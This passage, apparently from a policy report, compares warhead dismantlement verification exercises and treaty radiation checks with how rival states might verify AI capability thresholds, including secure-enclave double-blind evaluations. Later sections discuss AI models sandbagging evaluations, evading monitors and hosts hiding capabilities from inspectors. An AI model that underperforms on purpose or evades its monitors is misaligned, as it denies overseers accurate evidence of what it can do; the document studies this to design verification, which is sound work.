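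| Warhead Monitored Dismantlement, 2010–2011 | Burghfield, UK | Negotiate an agreement, then monitor the dismantlement of a mock-up |

In 2002 an American team played visitors from a foreign state in the area where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads. A glimpse of some of the work there could reveal design information. The visitors had instructions to learn as much as they could and to spot any mistake by the host. During the negotiations, small disagreements grew into mistrust before the two teams began to compromise.

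Burghfield's managers then let briefed staff answer questions in their own words, although a careless answer might reveal sensitive information. The visitors pressed them hard, and the staff disclosed nothing sensitive. Four years later, Pantex gave its staff scripted answers. The visitors at first wondered whether the staff really worked there, and their confidence improved only as the hosts told them more. The inspectors were judging the staff as well as the plant, and the scripts deprived them of evidence about the staff.

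After the Pantex exercise, the US and UK governments concluded that a plant could in principle admit inspectors to the necessary areas and still protect its secrets, but that the hosts could not have given the same access at an unclassified level. That is a large qualification, because a rival state's inspectors would have no clearance.

The 2008 exercise lasted two weeks in a working plant. Parts of the verification system, including continuous video surveillance, existed only on paper. No information barrier was available, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did its job by hand. Most of the lessons were practical. Inspectors needed a tool to line up each new photograph of a seal with the original, and each shift had to brief the next one carefully. The teams also had to step out of their roles to settle points that the procedures should have covered.

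### Measurements on real warheads

In April 2001 the two countries also used their detectors to measure British warheads and components at several stages of an actual dismantlement programme. Plant concludes that these must have been Chevaline warheads, which Britain had withdrawn from service in the 1990s. He points out that the Americans gained a rare chance to try their equipment on a warhead from outside their own arsenal.

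Later campaigns were better tests because they were blind. In 2003 the teams measured classified British objects without knowing what the sealed containers held. At Livermore in 2005 they measured American objects, then received a set of declarations like those a treaty might require. For each declaration, they had to agree whether their data were consistent with it, inconsistent with it or inconclusive. The organisers revealed what the objects were only after the teams had agreed on their answers. The joint report doesn't tally right and wrong answers, but it concludes that each technique could confirm some attributes of an object in a container and that no single technique could confirm all of them.

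Combining techniques would make a check much harder to fool, but each added measurement could also leak sensitive information. Firing neutrons at an item was the most promising way to see through shielding, but it exposes staff to more radiation, and both countries' weapons plants allowed only limited use of it.

The two teams also worked out what inspectors would have to measure to call a warhead dismantled. For research purposes, they defined dismantlement as separating the warhead's fissile material (its plutonium or uranium) from its high explosives. One container enters the room and two leave, one for each material. Confirming that each holds the expected material is fairly easy. Confirming that the explosives container holds no fissile material is harder, because shielding could hide some. The hardest part is confirming that all the fissile material ended up in the right container,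 because the host might have kept some back.

Inspectors could answer that question directly by showing that the outgoing container held everything that had come in, but the technology to do this was not ready in 2015. Without it, they would have to identify every other place the material might be and search them all.

### Tachonia and Avalonia

The Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise dealt with this by limiting the area to be monitored. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played Tachonia, the inspector, and the British played Avalonia, the host. Both fictional countries had nuclear weapons and had agreed to reduce them. Over about 18 months, they negotiated which radiation detectors and custody equipment the inspectors could use, and then a protocol for using them. In November 2011 the Tachonian inspectors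 monitored the dismantlement of a detailed mock-up of an Avalonian warhead at Burghfield, which contained real fissile material and simulated explosives.

Inspectors could not search a whole weapons plant, so the teams put up a temporary barrier around the disassembly work. They called this a room within a room, and Tanner, Benz and colleagues (2014), in *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement*, describe it as a way to keep the chain of custody while technicians took the device apart. Several kinds of equipment guarded the boundary:

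- Tags gave each container an identity that nobody could easily copy.
- Seals and tamper-indicating panels would show whether anyone had opened a container or a wall.
- Cameras watched the area.
- Radiation portals, gateways fitted with detectors, checked what crossed the boundary for fissile material.

If nothing radioactive leaves except in the declared container, any missing material must still be inside, where the inspectors can look for it. The monitoring equipment also needed protection, so the teams tried out a British surveillance camera and an American enclosure that used optical fibre to reveal tampering.

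The exercise included a full chain of custody and actual procedures for authenticating equipment, which earlier exercises had mostly left out. The radiation measurements were less satisfactory. The mass estimate from TRADS, Sandia's attribute system, depended heavily on assumptions about the object it was measuring. The teams measured the same mock-up again in 2013 and 2014 to understand the results. They could check the assumptions because they knew how the mock-up was built, but an inspector working behind an information barrier would not know that about a warhead.

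### Who may authenticate the equipment

The worst trouble in the exercise came from the inspectors' authentication of the equipment. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Hauck and Russell's account. The inspectors had not expected to explain why they were running a particular check, or why they wanted to accept or reject a piece of equipment. The host had expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could make the host appear noncompliant. The inspectors found the host team's requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling", and when they refused to explain, the host began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

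Both positions make sense. If an inspector explains why a circuit board looks suspicious, the host learns which kinds of tampering the inspector can detect. But a host that accepts a rejection without reasons has no defence against an inspector who is mistaken or wants the treaty to fail. Warhead inspectors need to hide few of their methods, but authentication is an exception, and it was enough to cause a quarrel between close allies. Inspectors of AI models would want to hide most of their test, so they should expect the same complaint on a larger scale.

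The teams also reported that authentication by the inspectors conflicted with the host's certification of the same equipment. If inspectors take a device away to examine it, the host can no longer be sure that they have not added something to it. If the host then checks it in private, the inspectors can no longer be sure that it is authentic.

In 2013 the two countries began designing a radiation portal together, hoping to satisfy both sides from the start. They wanted it to detect small quantities of fissile material and planned to demonstrate it in a nuclear weapons facility. At a workshop in 2014 they reviewed which authentication methods had worked in the exercise, and support grew for developing equipment jointly. The portal was still under development when they published their report in 2015.

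### Torland and Luvania

Britain's work with Norway had to avoid classified information. The Norwegians played Torland, a nuclear state with ten remaining bombs of a type called Odin. The British played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to verify the dismantlement of one of the bombs. The mock weapon contained cobalt-60. A UK-Norway Initiative presentation lists a dry run in November 2008, a familiarisation visit that December during which the inspectors saw the mock plant and negotiated terms, and the full inspection in June 2009.

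The UK-Norway Initiative's 2010 working paper describes how inspectors handed over phones and watches and went through a metal detector before entering the high-security area. Guards and staff escorted them, and covers hid sensitive objects. The inspectors took notes on numbered pads, and the host read the notes before releasing them.

The inspectors began by sweeping the empty rooms with gamma-ray and neutron detectors to check that the host had not hidden radioactive material there. Using both kinds made it harder to conceal a source with shielding. They then sealed the places through which material might leave. As the host dismantled the bomb over several days, the inspectors used the information barrier to check the container that was supposed to hold the pit. They used ordinary detectors to check that all the other containers held no radioactive material before they left. The pit went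 into a monitored store.

The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to know that nobody had swapped them. They stuck glitter on each one in a random pattern and photographed it. Later they photographed it again and flicked between the two images on a screen, which made any difference easy to see. The comparison worked well, but there were problems with the seals. Some peeled off painted walls, others were awkwardly placed for photographs, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. Applying and checking so many seals also took a long time.

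Using more seals increases the number of false alarms too. Suppose a plant needs 100 seals and one intact seal in 200 looks altered, because it has peeled or the photograph is poor. The chance that at least one intact seal will look tampered with is:

1 − (0.995)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

The inspectors would then have to decide whether they had found evidence of cheating or just bad glue.

The host did not have enough staff both to escort the inspectors and to help them with their work, and at times some inspectors could have made measurements unsupervised. The participants also noticed that facts that are harmless individually may become sensitive when an inspector combines them. They suggested that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it had seen all of them.

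### High confidence, then low

After the June 2009 visit, the inspectors reported high confidence that the objects declared to be the Odin bomb and its containers had gone through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. Both teams reached these conclusions despite what they called obvious weaknesses in the verification methods and the host's security. They had also noticed several moments when the host might have diverted material, though they doubted that a real host would risk relying on opportunities it couldn't predict.

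The inspectors were confident in the chain of custody, but none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin. Seeing its casing and some redacted documents with serial numbers helped only a little. The two governments called this difficulty in confirming the object's identity the initialisation problem. It is another form of the reference-item difficulty, because perfect seals on a hoax item would show only that it was the same item at the end.

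The next exercise, in December 2010, was less friendly. Britain now played Torland, in a low-security building at one of its weapons laboratory's sites, and Norway sent the inspectors. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the exercise, the planners wanted to explore the effect of strict security, so they told the British hosts to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests instead of offering help.

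Torland, the host, refused to provide maps, allow GPS readings or describe how the weapon's container was made. It limited each visit to the storage building to four inspectors and 75 minutes. Luvania's inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but Torland included the time they spent changing into protective clothing. Torland justified the limits by explosive and radiation safety rules, but it also liked them because small, short visits were easier to control. Luvania had no way to separate the two motives, and a host with something to hide could cite the same rules.

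The inspectors completed their formal tasks but could not work out how a host might smuggle material out of the building. They also found it hard to judge whether a radiation measurement there could be spoofed, and their confidence was low. The two governments concluded that a cooperative host makes inspectors more confident. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of cooperation, because the building, the inspecting team and the task also changed, and the 2010 inspectors saw only a first visit to one facility instead of a whole dismantlement.

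It is also unclear how reliable these reports of confidence are. The published accounts of both exercises describe no host that tried to cheat, so nobody learned how often the inspectors would have caught one. A helpful host can make inspectors confident whether or not it is honest. However, according to Plant, Norwegian participants later said the 2010 exercise had convinced them that the security concerns their British colleagues kept raising were genuine.

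In December 2011 Britain and Norway presented their findings to experts from 12 states without nuclear weapons, with American specialists also present. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop, a discussion of "how much confidence is enough?" produced neither a figure nor a way to measure confidence. Some delegates found the scenario realistic but warned that real inspections might be more hostile. Others pointed out that players from different cultures might have produced different results. The Norwegians' excellent English had also helped the exercise. The delegates considered a purpose-built dismantlement plant, which would contain fewer unrelated secrets, but thought it would probably cost too much.

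From 2013 to 2015, the Initiative and King's College London studied the human side of the problem in controlled exercises at a Norwegian reactor site.

### More countries, fewer warheads

Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States then formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. The *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) presents the partnership as building on both earlier programmes. In October 2017 it held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The players used casings and containers from a retired British bomb and followed realistic handling procedures. They monitored the withdrawal of warheads from deployment instead of their dismantlement, which Plant considers closer to what the next arms control treaties might require. He adds that it was the first time the United States had worked on verification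 research with states without nuclear weapons.

By 2019 the partners had published only general accounts of LETTERPRESS. Plant also noticed that they first promised a model verification protocol but later offered only "model verification strategies". He thinks this may mean that Britain and the United States were wary of anything resembling a real commitment. He estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on this research and judges that for most of its duration the programme served diplomacy more than technical progress.

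The largest group is the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the United States launched in 2015. A 2024 IPNDV working paper lists 30 states, including three with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and the United States) but not Russia or China. The group first divided the dismantlement of a single warhead into 14 steps. It then studied how to verify declarations and reductions, and began a third phase in March 2020 (CBRNE Central, 2020). In the IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants concluded that tough challenges remained but that suitable technologies and procedures should make multilateral monitoring possible. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, still recommends that governments support the partnership.

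### No rivals in the room

The US–UK programme went furthest because a failure would have done little harm. If a barrier had leaked, the other country would have received information that the 1958 agreement already allowed it to have and required it to protect. The joint report describes this as an advantage, since engineers could try unproven equipment on real warheads. But neither side had to rely on the equipment to keep a secret from the other. The Americans also had little reason to plant a transmitter at Burghfield, or the British to present a fake warhead.

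The UK–Norway programme came closer than the US–UK one to the legal problem of an inspection, because Norway had no right to warhead information. The planners solved this by keeping warhead information out of the exercises, so a leak from the 2009 barrier would have revealed information only about cobalt. The hosts in the 2010 exercise were difficult because the planners had asked them to be, and both teams met on the third day to discuss how it had gone.

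The exercises are therefore good evidence that inspectors can work in a weapons plant and follow an item through it for days without stopping its operations. They are weak evidence about whether inspectors would catch a determined cheat, and the Luvanian inspectors warned that a host with the resources of a state could, given enough time, exploit any weakness in the seals.

Rivals have also worked together on warhead verification, but the Trilateral Initiative ended before any inspections under it began. In 2014 British specialists met staff of China's nuclear weapons laboratory to discuss verification. The only public detail Plant found about the exchange was that it took place in Mianyang.

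## What a test of an AI capability threshold would have to show

An information barrier can report an answer only after the two sides have agreed on an exact question. Warhead researchers chose questions such as whether an item contains at least 500 grams of plutonium. Negotiators of an AI agreement could ask a barrier to certify either that a model crosses a capability threshold or that it stays below it. These claims need very different evidence, even though each is the denial of the other.

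Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three difficulties for countries that want to evaluate each other's models. The countries have to test the right model, keep the process secure for both sides, and use tests that work. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if engineers solve the first two, many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, because the science of evaluations is still young.

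### One success or no successes at all

A model's score depends on the elicitation method that the tester uses. Let A be the set of all methods available to the people the agreement is worried about, and let S(a) be the model's score under method a. The model's capability is the highest score that any of these methods produces:

C = max S(a), over every a in A

If the threshold is T, the two claims are:

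- The model crosses the threshold if S(a) ≥ T for at least one a in A.
- The model stays under the threshold if S(a) < T for every a in A.

An inspector has time to try only some of the methods. The best score among them is a lower limit on the model's capability, C. If that score reaches T, the model has crossed the threshold. If it doesn't, the inspector knows only that the methods tried so far did not reach T.

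Suppose the threshold is 50 percent on a test of hacking skill, and a model scores 12 percent with a plain prompt, 31 percent with software tools and 58 percent after a week of fine-tuning. An inspector who stops after the first two methods will wrongly conclude that the model is under the threshold, even if everyone involved is honest.

A test can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts, an inspector who tries 50 times has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed. The inspector would need about 300 failed attempts to be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below 1 percent. The Trilateral Initiative used the same arithmetic to reach the same number for its plutonium containers, but its inspectors could choose containers at random from the whole store. Three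 hundred failures with one prompt don't show how often the model would succeed with a different prompt, and nobody can sample at random from all possible methods, because some haven't been thought of yet.

A better tool or prompting technique can raise a model's capability without changing its weights, whereas the amount of plutonium in a warhead does not change when detectors improve. A finding that a model stays under a threshold is therefore meaningful only if it comes with a date, a list of methods and the amount of effort. An inspector could check the claim "no success in 300 attempts by five specialists over four weeks, with fine-tuning allowed", but not the claim "the model cannot do this".

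Negotiators would also have to decide whose methods belong in A. A member of the public who can only type into a chat window has far fewer methods than a state that holds the weights. If the agreement is meant to restrain the host state, A has to include everything the host's engineers, who know the model best, could do.

### Two thresholds that companies already use

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

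In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached it. Several results supported the declaration:

| Evidence | What a machine could record | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks | Number of tasks solved | Whether the model had met the answers in training |
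| Many more successes than OpenAI's previous model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | Number of working attacks | How many successes are enough |
| New attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, in tests led by experts | Whether the model's commands ran on the target machine | Whether the targets were hard enough, and how much the experts had helped |

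OpenAI built the V8 test because it suspected that the older benchmark was contaminated. The attacks in the last row are the strongest evidence. Astra broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. Each attack either works or fails, so a machine could record a yes or no. The overall verdict is harder to automate because "many" systems and "without human intervention" are not measurements. OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing all the evidence together.

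Two rival states could replace these phrases with numbers. They might agree on 30 targets, count an attack only if no person had intervened, and say that a model crosses the threshold if it defeats at least ten. A barrier could then show the result with a single lamp. Unlike a plutonium measurement, however, this test may produce a new weapon each time the model succeeds. During the V8 test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The barrier would have to keep such discoveries from both governments, or the governments would have to agree in advance who received them.

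Anthropic, another American developer, has a threshold called CB-2 for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 it declared that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached this threshold. No single event could prove such a claim. Nobody can responsibly test it by letting a model help make a new weapon, so evidence has to come from substitutes, such as exam questions, plans that specialists grade, or laboratory work with harmless materials. A machine could compare each score with a limit, but the claim would still depend on people judging whether the substitutes resembled the real task and whether the testers had tried hard enough.

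OpenAI had strong preliminary results but no proof, so its August statement made neither of the two claims. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. A barrier with only two lamps cannot show this uncertainty. The American and British teams that measured sealed containers in 2005 could answer "inconclusive", and an AI agreement would need either a similar answer or a rule about which side an uncertain result counts against.

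A low score could also be deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected. OpenAI has seen this mostly when it instructed the model to behave that way, and it does not claim that Astra sandbags on its own initiative. This would do little to reassure an inspector from a rival state, because the host could give the same instruction.

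### The attribute and the template of a model

Warhead inspectors measure an item's attributes or compare the item with a template. The closest thing to an attribute for an AI model is its score on an agreed set of tasks, compared with an agreed limit. This works well for showing that a model crosses a threshold, because a score of 20 out of 20 is hard to get by accident. A low score is poor evidence that the model is below the threshold, because the host can train it to answer badly.

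One possible template is a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that would let an inspector establish that two files are identical. This could save work, because inspectors could test one copy thoroughly and then only confirm that other copies match it. But the fingerprint doesn't show what a model can do. Two warheads of the same type give off nearly the same radiation, so TRIS, the American template system, can accept small differences. With a model, a little fine-tuning may greatly change an ability while barely changing the weights, and two models trained separately may have the same abilities but entirely different weights. Similarity between weights therefore can't replace a test of what the model does.

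The other form is a behavioural comparison, in which the two sides could choose a reference model that both accept as safe, give it and the new model the same tasks, and check whether the new one does better. This would avoid arguments over an absolute limit, an advantage it shares with warhead templates. But some methods of eliciting a capability might work on the new model and not on the reference model, so the inspector would still have to search for the best way to test each one.

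### How the missile treaties measured absence

Most warhead information barriers are used to prove that a weapon is present. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026) cites two systems as typical, TRIS and TRADS, and both look for the radiation of a real weapon. To cheat them, a host has to make an object that emits the right signal. A test for a ceiling on AI capability reverses this, because the host passes if the inspector finds nothing.

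The missile treaties offer a closer precedent. They mostly did not cover warheads, but they included some simple neutron measurements. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia conference paper, describes the INF Treaty's provision for these measurements as the only part of the treaty's verification rules that dealt with the nuclear components of weapons.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range Soviet SS-25, which carried one. American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured the neutrons from both types of missile at two Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the data. On later visits, inspectors measured canisters from the outside and compared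 the results with this benchmark. If the readings differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even if every reading matched, inspectors could have one canister opened at random.

This was a template test with a very wide tolerance, which was enough because the two missiles were so different. Three warheads similar to the single one would emit about three times as many neutrons, 200 percent above the benchmark. A genuine SS-25 also emits neutrons, so the inspectors established that a banned missile was absent by matching a permitted pattern.

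Under START and New START, inspectors used the same kind of equipment to show that an object contained nothing nuclear. Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the detectors, explains that the purpose had changed but the measurements had not. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to START, sets out the steps for an object on the front of a missile that the host declares to be non-nuclear:

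1. The host's staff measure the background radiation twice, at least ten metres from the object, and average the two counts to get B.
2. The two sides calculate a comparison number, B + 4√B, and round it up.
3. The inspectors choose a point on the object, and the host's staff take two measurements there.
4. If the average of these is no higher than the comparison number, the object "is, in fact, a non-nuclear object".

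If B is 100, the comparison number is 140. Random variation alone would give the difference between the two averages a typical error of about √100, or 10, so a harmless object would fail only if the difference came out four typical errors too high. That should happen about once in 30,000 inspections. An object that added 80 counts to the background would pass about once in 1,000 inspections.

For the containers of some cruise missiles, START also let inspectors check whether a warhead inside would be detectable before they relied on a reading that showed none. They could have a small neutron source placed inside the closed container and measure how much of its radiation got out. They then measured the same source at the same distance without the container. If less than half of the neutrons came through at any point, they recorded this in the inspection report.

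### Why a missing skill is harder to establish

The neutron check works because the host can't change the rate at which plutonium emits neutrons. A gram of plutonium-240 emits about a thousand neutrons a second, so four kilograms of plutonium with 5 percent plutonium-240 would emit about 200,000. The source that American inspectors used to test their detectors under New START emitted about 3,000 a second. The host can only shield the plutonium, and inspectors can measure the shielding.

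An AI model may show no sign of a skill until somebody finds the right way to ask for it. Inspectors can check whether a container would hide a warhead by putting a neutron source inside, because the walls block neutrons from the source and from a warhead in much the same way. AI testing has no equivalent. An inspector could plant a known skill in a copy of the model, tell the copy to hide it, and see whether the elicitation methods brought it out. Success would be encouraging, but the same methods might still miss a skill that the model acquired in ordinary training.

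The treaties also had a remedy when a measurement looked wrong. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside the canister, which the Soviet Union could accept because seeing the missile revealed little. There is no similar remedy for an AI model. Giving an inspector the weights would hand over what the host wants to protect, and the inspector still could not tell from them what the model can do.

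Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they occur. Methods for working out how a neural network operates from its internal parts do not yet give evidence that experts in the field would generally accept. This argument is strongest for the claim that a model stays under a threshold. Evidence that a model has crossed one can be quite objective, because another expert can run the same attack and see whether it works.

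An absence measurement that counts neutrons could miss a weapon containing only uranium, because uranium emits so few of them. Glaser suggests instead estimating how much shielding the container has and then looking for a gamma ray from uranium-238 at 1.001 MeV. He adds that under this method some harmless objects, such as training dummies made with depleted uranium, might have to be declared as if they were warheads.

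So START's "non-nuclear" also meant non-nuclear according to one agreed method. The two governments wrote that method into the treaty, so inspectors didn't have to argue about it at the missile base. An AI agreement could likewise count a model as under the threshold if it fails agreed tests after an agreed amount of effort. This would make the claim precise enough for a barrier to report. Whether it would make anybody safer depends on how close the agreed effort comes to what the host could do in private, and the gap is likely to be much wider for a model than for a metal object.

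Before START inspectors could use a new type of detector, they had to offer the host country one to buy or examine, and the host had 30 days to decide whether to allow it. According to Sandia, Russia also inspected the newer New START detectors for 30 days. In an AI test, letting the tested party examine the test beforehand could ruin the result.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put this conflict into set notation. They write M for the model's owner, who is the host here, and E for the evaluator, who is the inspector. Each has a set of information:

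- I_M and I_E are everything that M and E know.
- P_M and P_E are the parts that each wants to keep from the other.
- R_E is what E requires from M for the evaluation, and R_M is what M requires from E.

A privacy problem exists if one side requires something the other wants to keep private, that is, if P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty. If both are non-empty, the problem is mutual.

Suppose an inspector wants to fine-tune the host's model to see whether it has a hidden skill, and asks for the weights. The host, for its part, wants a log of everything the inspector does, to be sure that nobody is copying the model. The log would contain the inspector's secret test questions. Then:

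P_M ∩ R_E = {the weights}

P_E ∩ R_M = {the log}

Neither request is unreasonable. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, so "proof that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits" belongs in R_M even if the owner has no interest in the questions themselves. They point out that an owner who doesn't need to see the test may therefore still demand to watch it.

A warhead barrier shrinks R_E to a yes or no and an assurance that the answer is genuine. It does not need to shrink R_M, because P_E ∩ R_M is nearly empty in a warhead inspection. An AI barrier would have to shrink both R_E and R_M.

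Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show why evaluators need secrecy. Software in some of the company's cars recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and changed how the emission controls worked. Its designers could do this because they knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer may find it easier to cheat, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

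Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that evaluators do better work when the owner can see their methods. After reading the final report of an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known what the auditors were doing. In the earlier formula, the owner's knowledge adds to the methods the inspector tries, which brings the measured maximum closer to the true one. Bucknall and colleagues reply that owners could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information about the model, though evaluators would have to rediscover some of what the owners already know. When a company wants its auditor to succeed, there is a real choice about whether the auditor should share its methods. The objection matters little between rival states, because a host that wants a low score has no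 reason to suggest better methods.

Secrecy complicates even the easier claim, that a model has crossed the threshold. If an inspector's barrier indicates that it has, the host will want to see the demonstration before it accepts the result and stops using the model. But the demonstration consists of the prompts and tools that worked, which are what the inspector most wants to hide.

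## Running the test inside secure hardware

An AI barrier has to hide the host's weights from the inspector and the inspector's test from the host while still producing a score. The closest existing counterpart to the warhead inspectors' sealed box is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Chip makers developed enclaves so that cloud customers could hide their data from the cloud company. AI testers began adapting them in 2024, and in 2026 they used one to test a Google model on secret questions without seeing its weights.

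### From the key in the chip to a signed report

The owner of a computer can normally read everything in its memory, and can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls protection against unwanted reading "privacy" and protection against false results "veracity". An inspector who tests a model on somebody else's machine needs both, because the operator might copy the questions or invent the answers.

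The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and can use it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key to show that it belongs to a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates, none of the later steps can be trusted.

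Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops, so any data left in memory becomes unreadable. Designers of warhead barriers struggled to prove that their equipment had erased every copy of a spectrum. With an enclave, the two sides only have to be sure that the chip has destroyed one key.

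The next step is attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of the software it is running. As the machine starts up, each layer of software calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that any change would alter) of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the full set of hashes, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test. Before sending any data, a user checks three things:

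- The signature leads back to a certificate from the manufacturer.
- The report contains a random number that the user has just sent, so it cannot be an old report.
- Every hash matches the software that the user expects.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The user encrypts the data with this key, and only that enclave can decrypt the data.

A hash means little to a user who doesn't know which software produced it. The software therefore has to be public and reproducible, so that anyone who builds it from the source code gets the same file and hash. Users can build it themselves or rely on somebody they trust, and a single honest builder who published a mismatch would expose a substituted program. The software must also give nobody a way in or out. An administrator who could log in remotely after the attestation could change the program, so enclave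 developers use an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled.

Users cannot rebuild the lowest layers, which are the manufacturer's closed code. Trask and colleagues accept that users must trust the manufacturer for these layers, but argue that the danger is limited. Every buyer gets the same code, so a cloud company cannot use it to target a particular user. The signed report also includes the code's version, so a user can refuse versions with known faults.

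### Two owners and one computation

An ordinary cloud customer wants to hide data from the cloud company, but the two parties to an AI test also want to hide data from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with an old cryptography puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a simple public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation before sending a balance.

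OpenMined, a nonprofit organisation, has built software called PySyft that applies this idea to AI tests. With the model's owner as host and the evaluator as inspector, the procedure runs as follows:

1. One side starts an enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
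3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. Each side uploads its secrets in encrypted form, the host its weights and the inspector its questions, together with the code to run them.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to the parties that the two sides chose in advance.
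7. The enclave shuts down.

The power to switch the enclave off resembles the host's veto in the zero-knowledge warhead protocol, so rivals would probably have to limit the number of interrupted runs, just as that protocol limits vetoes.

Step 5 is difficult because each side might have to approve code it is not allowed to read. A developer's code for running a model may contain trade secrets, and an inspector's code may reveal how the inspector tests. The millionaires avoid this problem because only their balances are secret, so both can read the whole program.

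Trask and colleagues point out that any such program can be broken into smaller and smaller functions, until the pieces are too elementary to be secret. Multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, is a standard operation in every AI software library. The host can therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list. The list includes arithmetic but excludes anything that could send data over a network or write it where it might escape. If the host hides 40 lines, the inspector learns that they can't send the questions out, but not which calculations they perform or in what order. The inspector can hide lines of its own test code in the same way.

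The list prevents leaks but not wrong answers. A neural network consists almost entirely of arithmetic that the list permits, so a host could use permitted operations to build a filter that recognised dangerous questions and spoiled the model's replies. A host that had trained its model to sandbag would not need hidden code. An enclave can establish that the approved programs ran on the files the two sides uploaded, but not that the model performed as well as it could.

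### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small, freely available model from 2019, instead of one of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of its confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 AI chip. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation.

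Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 percent. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what the computer should do. The participants asked for a simpler way to check that everything was in order, like the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. That would suit companies that trust their software suppliers, but inspectors from a rival state would want stronger evidence.

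The secrecy was also incomplete. Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic had access to the institute's evaluation code and that only the dataset was hidden from it. The researcher who proposed the test could see the model's full architecture. This did no harm because both assets were public. The 2009 Norwegian exercise similarly used a mock weapon that contained only cobalt.

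Beers and Toner thought that the research problems were solved and that running the largest models this way would mainly take engineering. OpenMined was more cautious. Its retrospective, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledged that the pilot had not reached the central goal of having two organisations protect real secrets from each other.

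### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Google announced in August 2026 that it had reached that goal, in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical report. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google DeepMind keeps secret.

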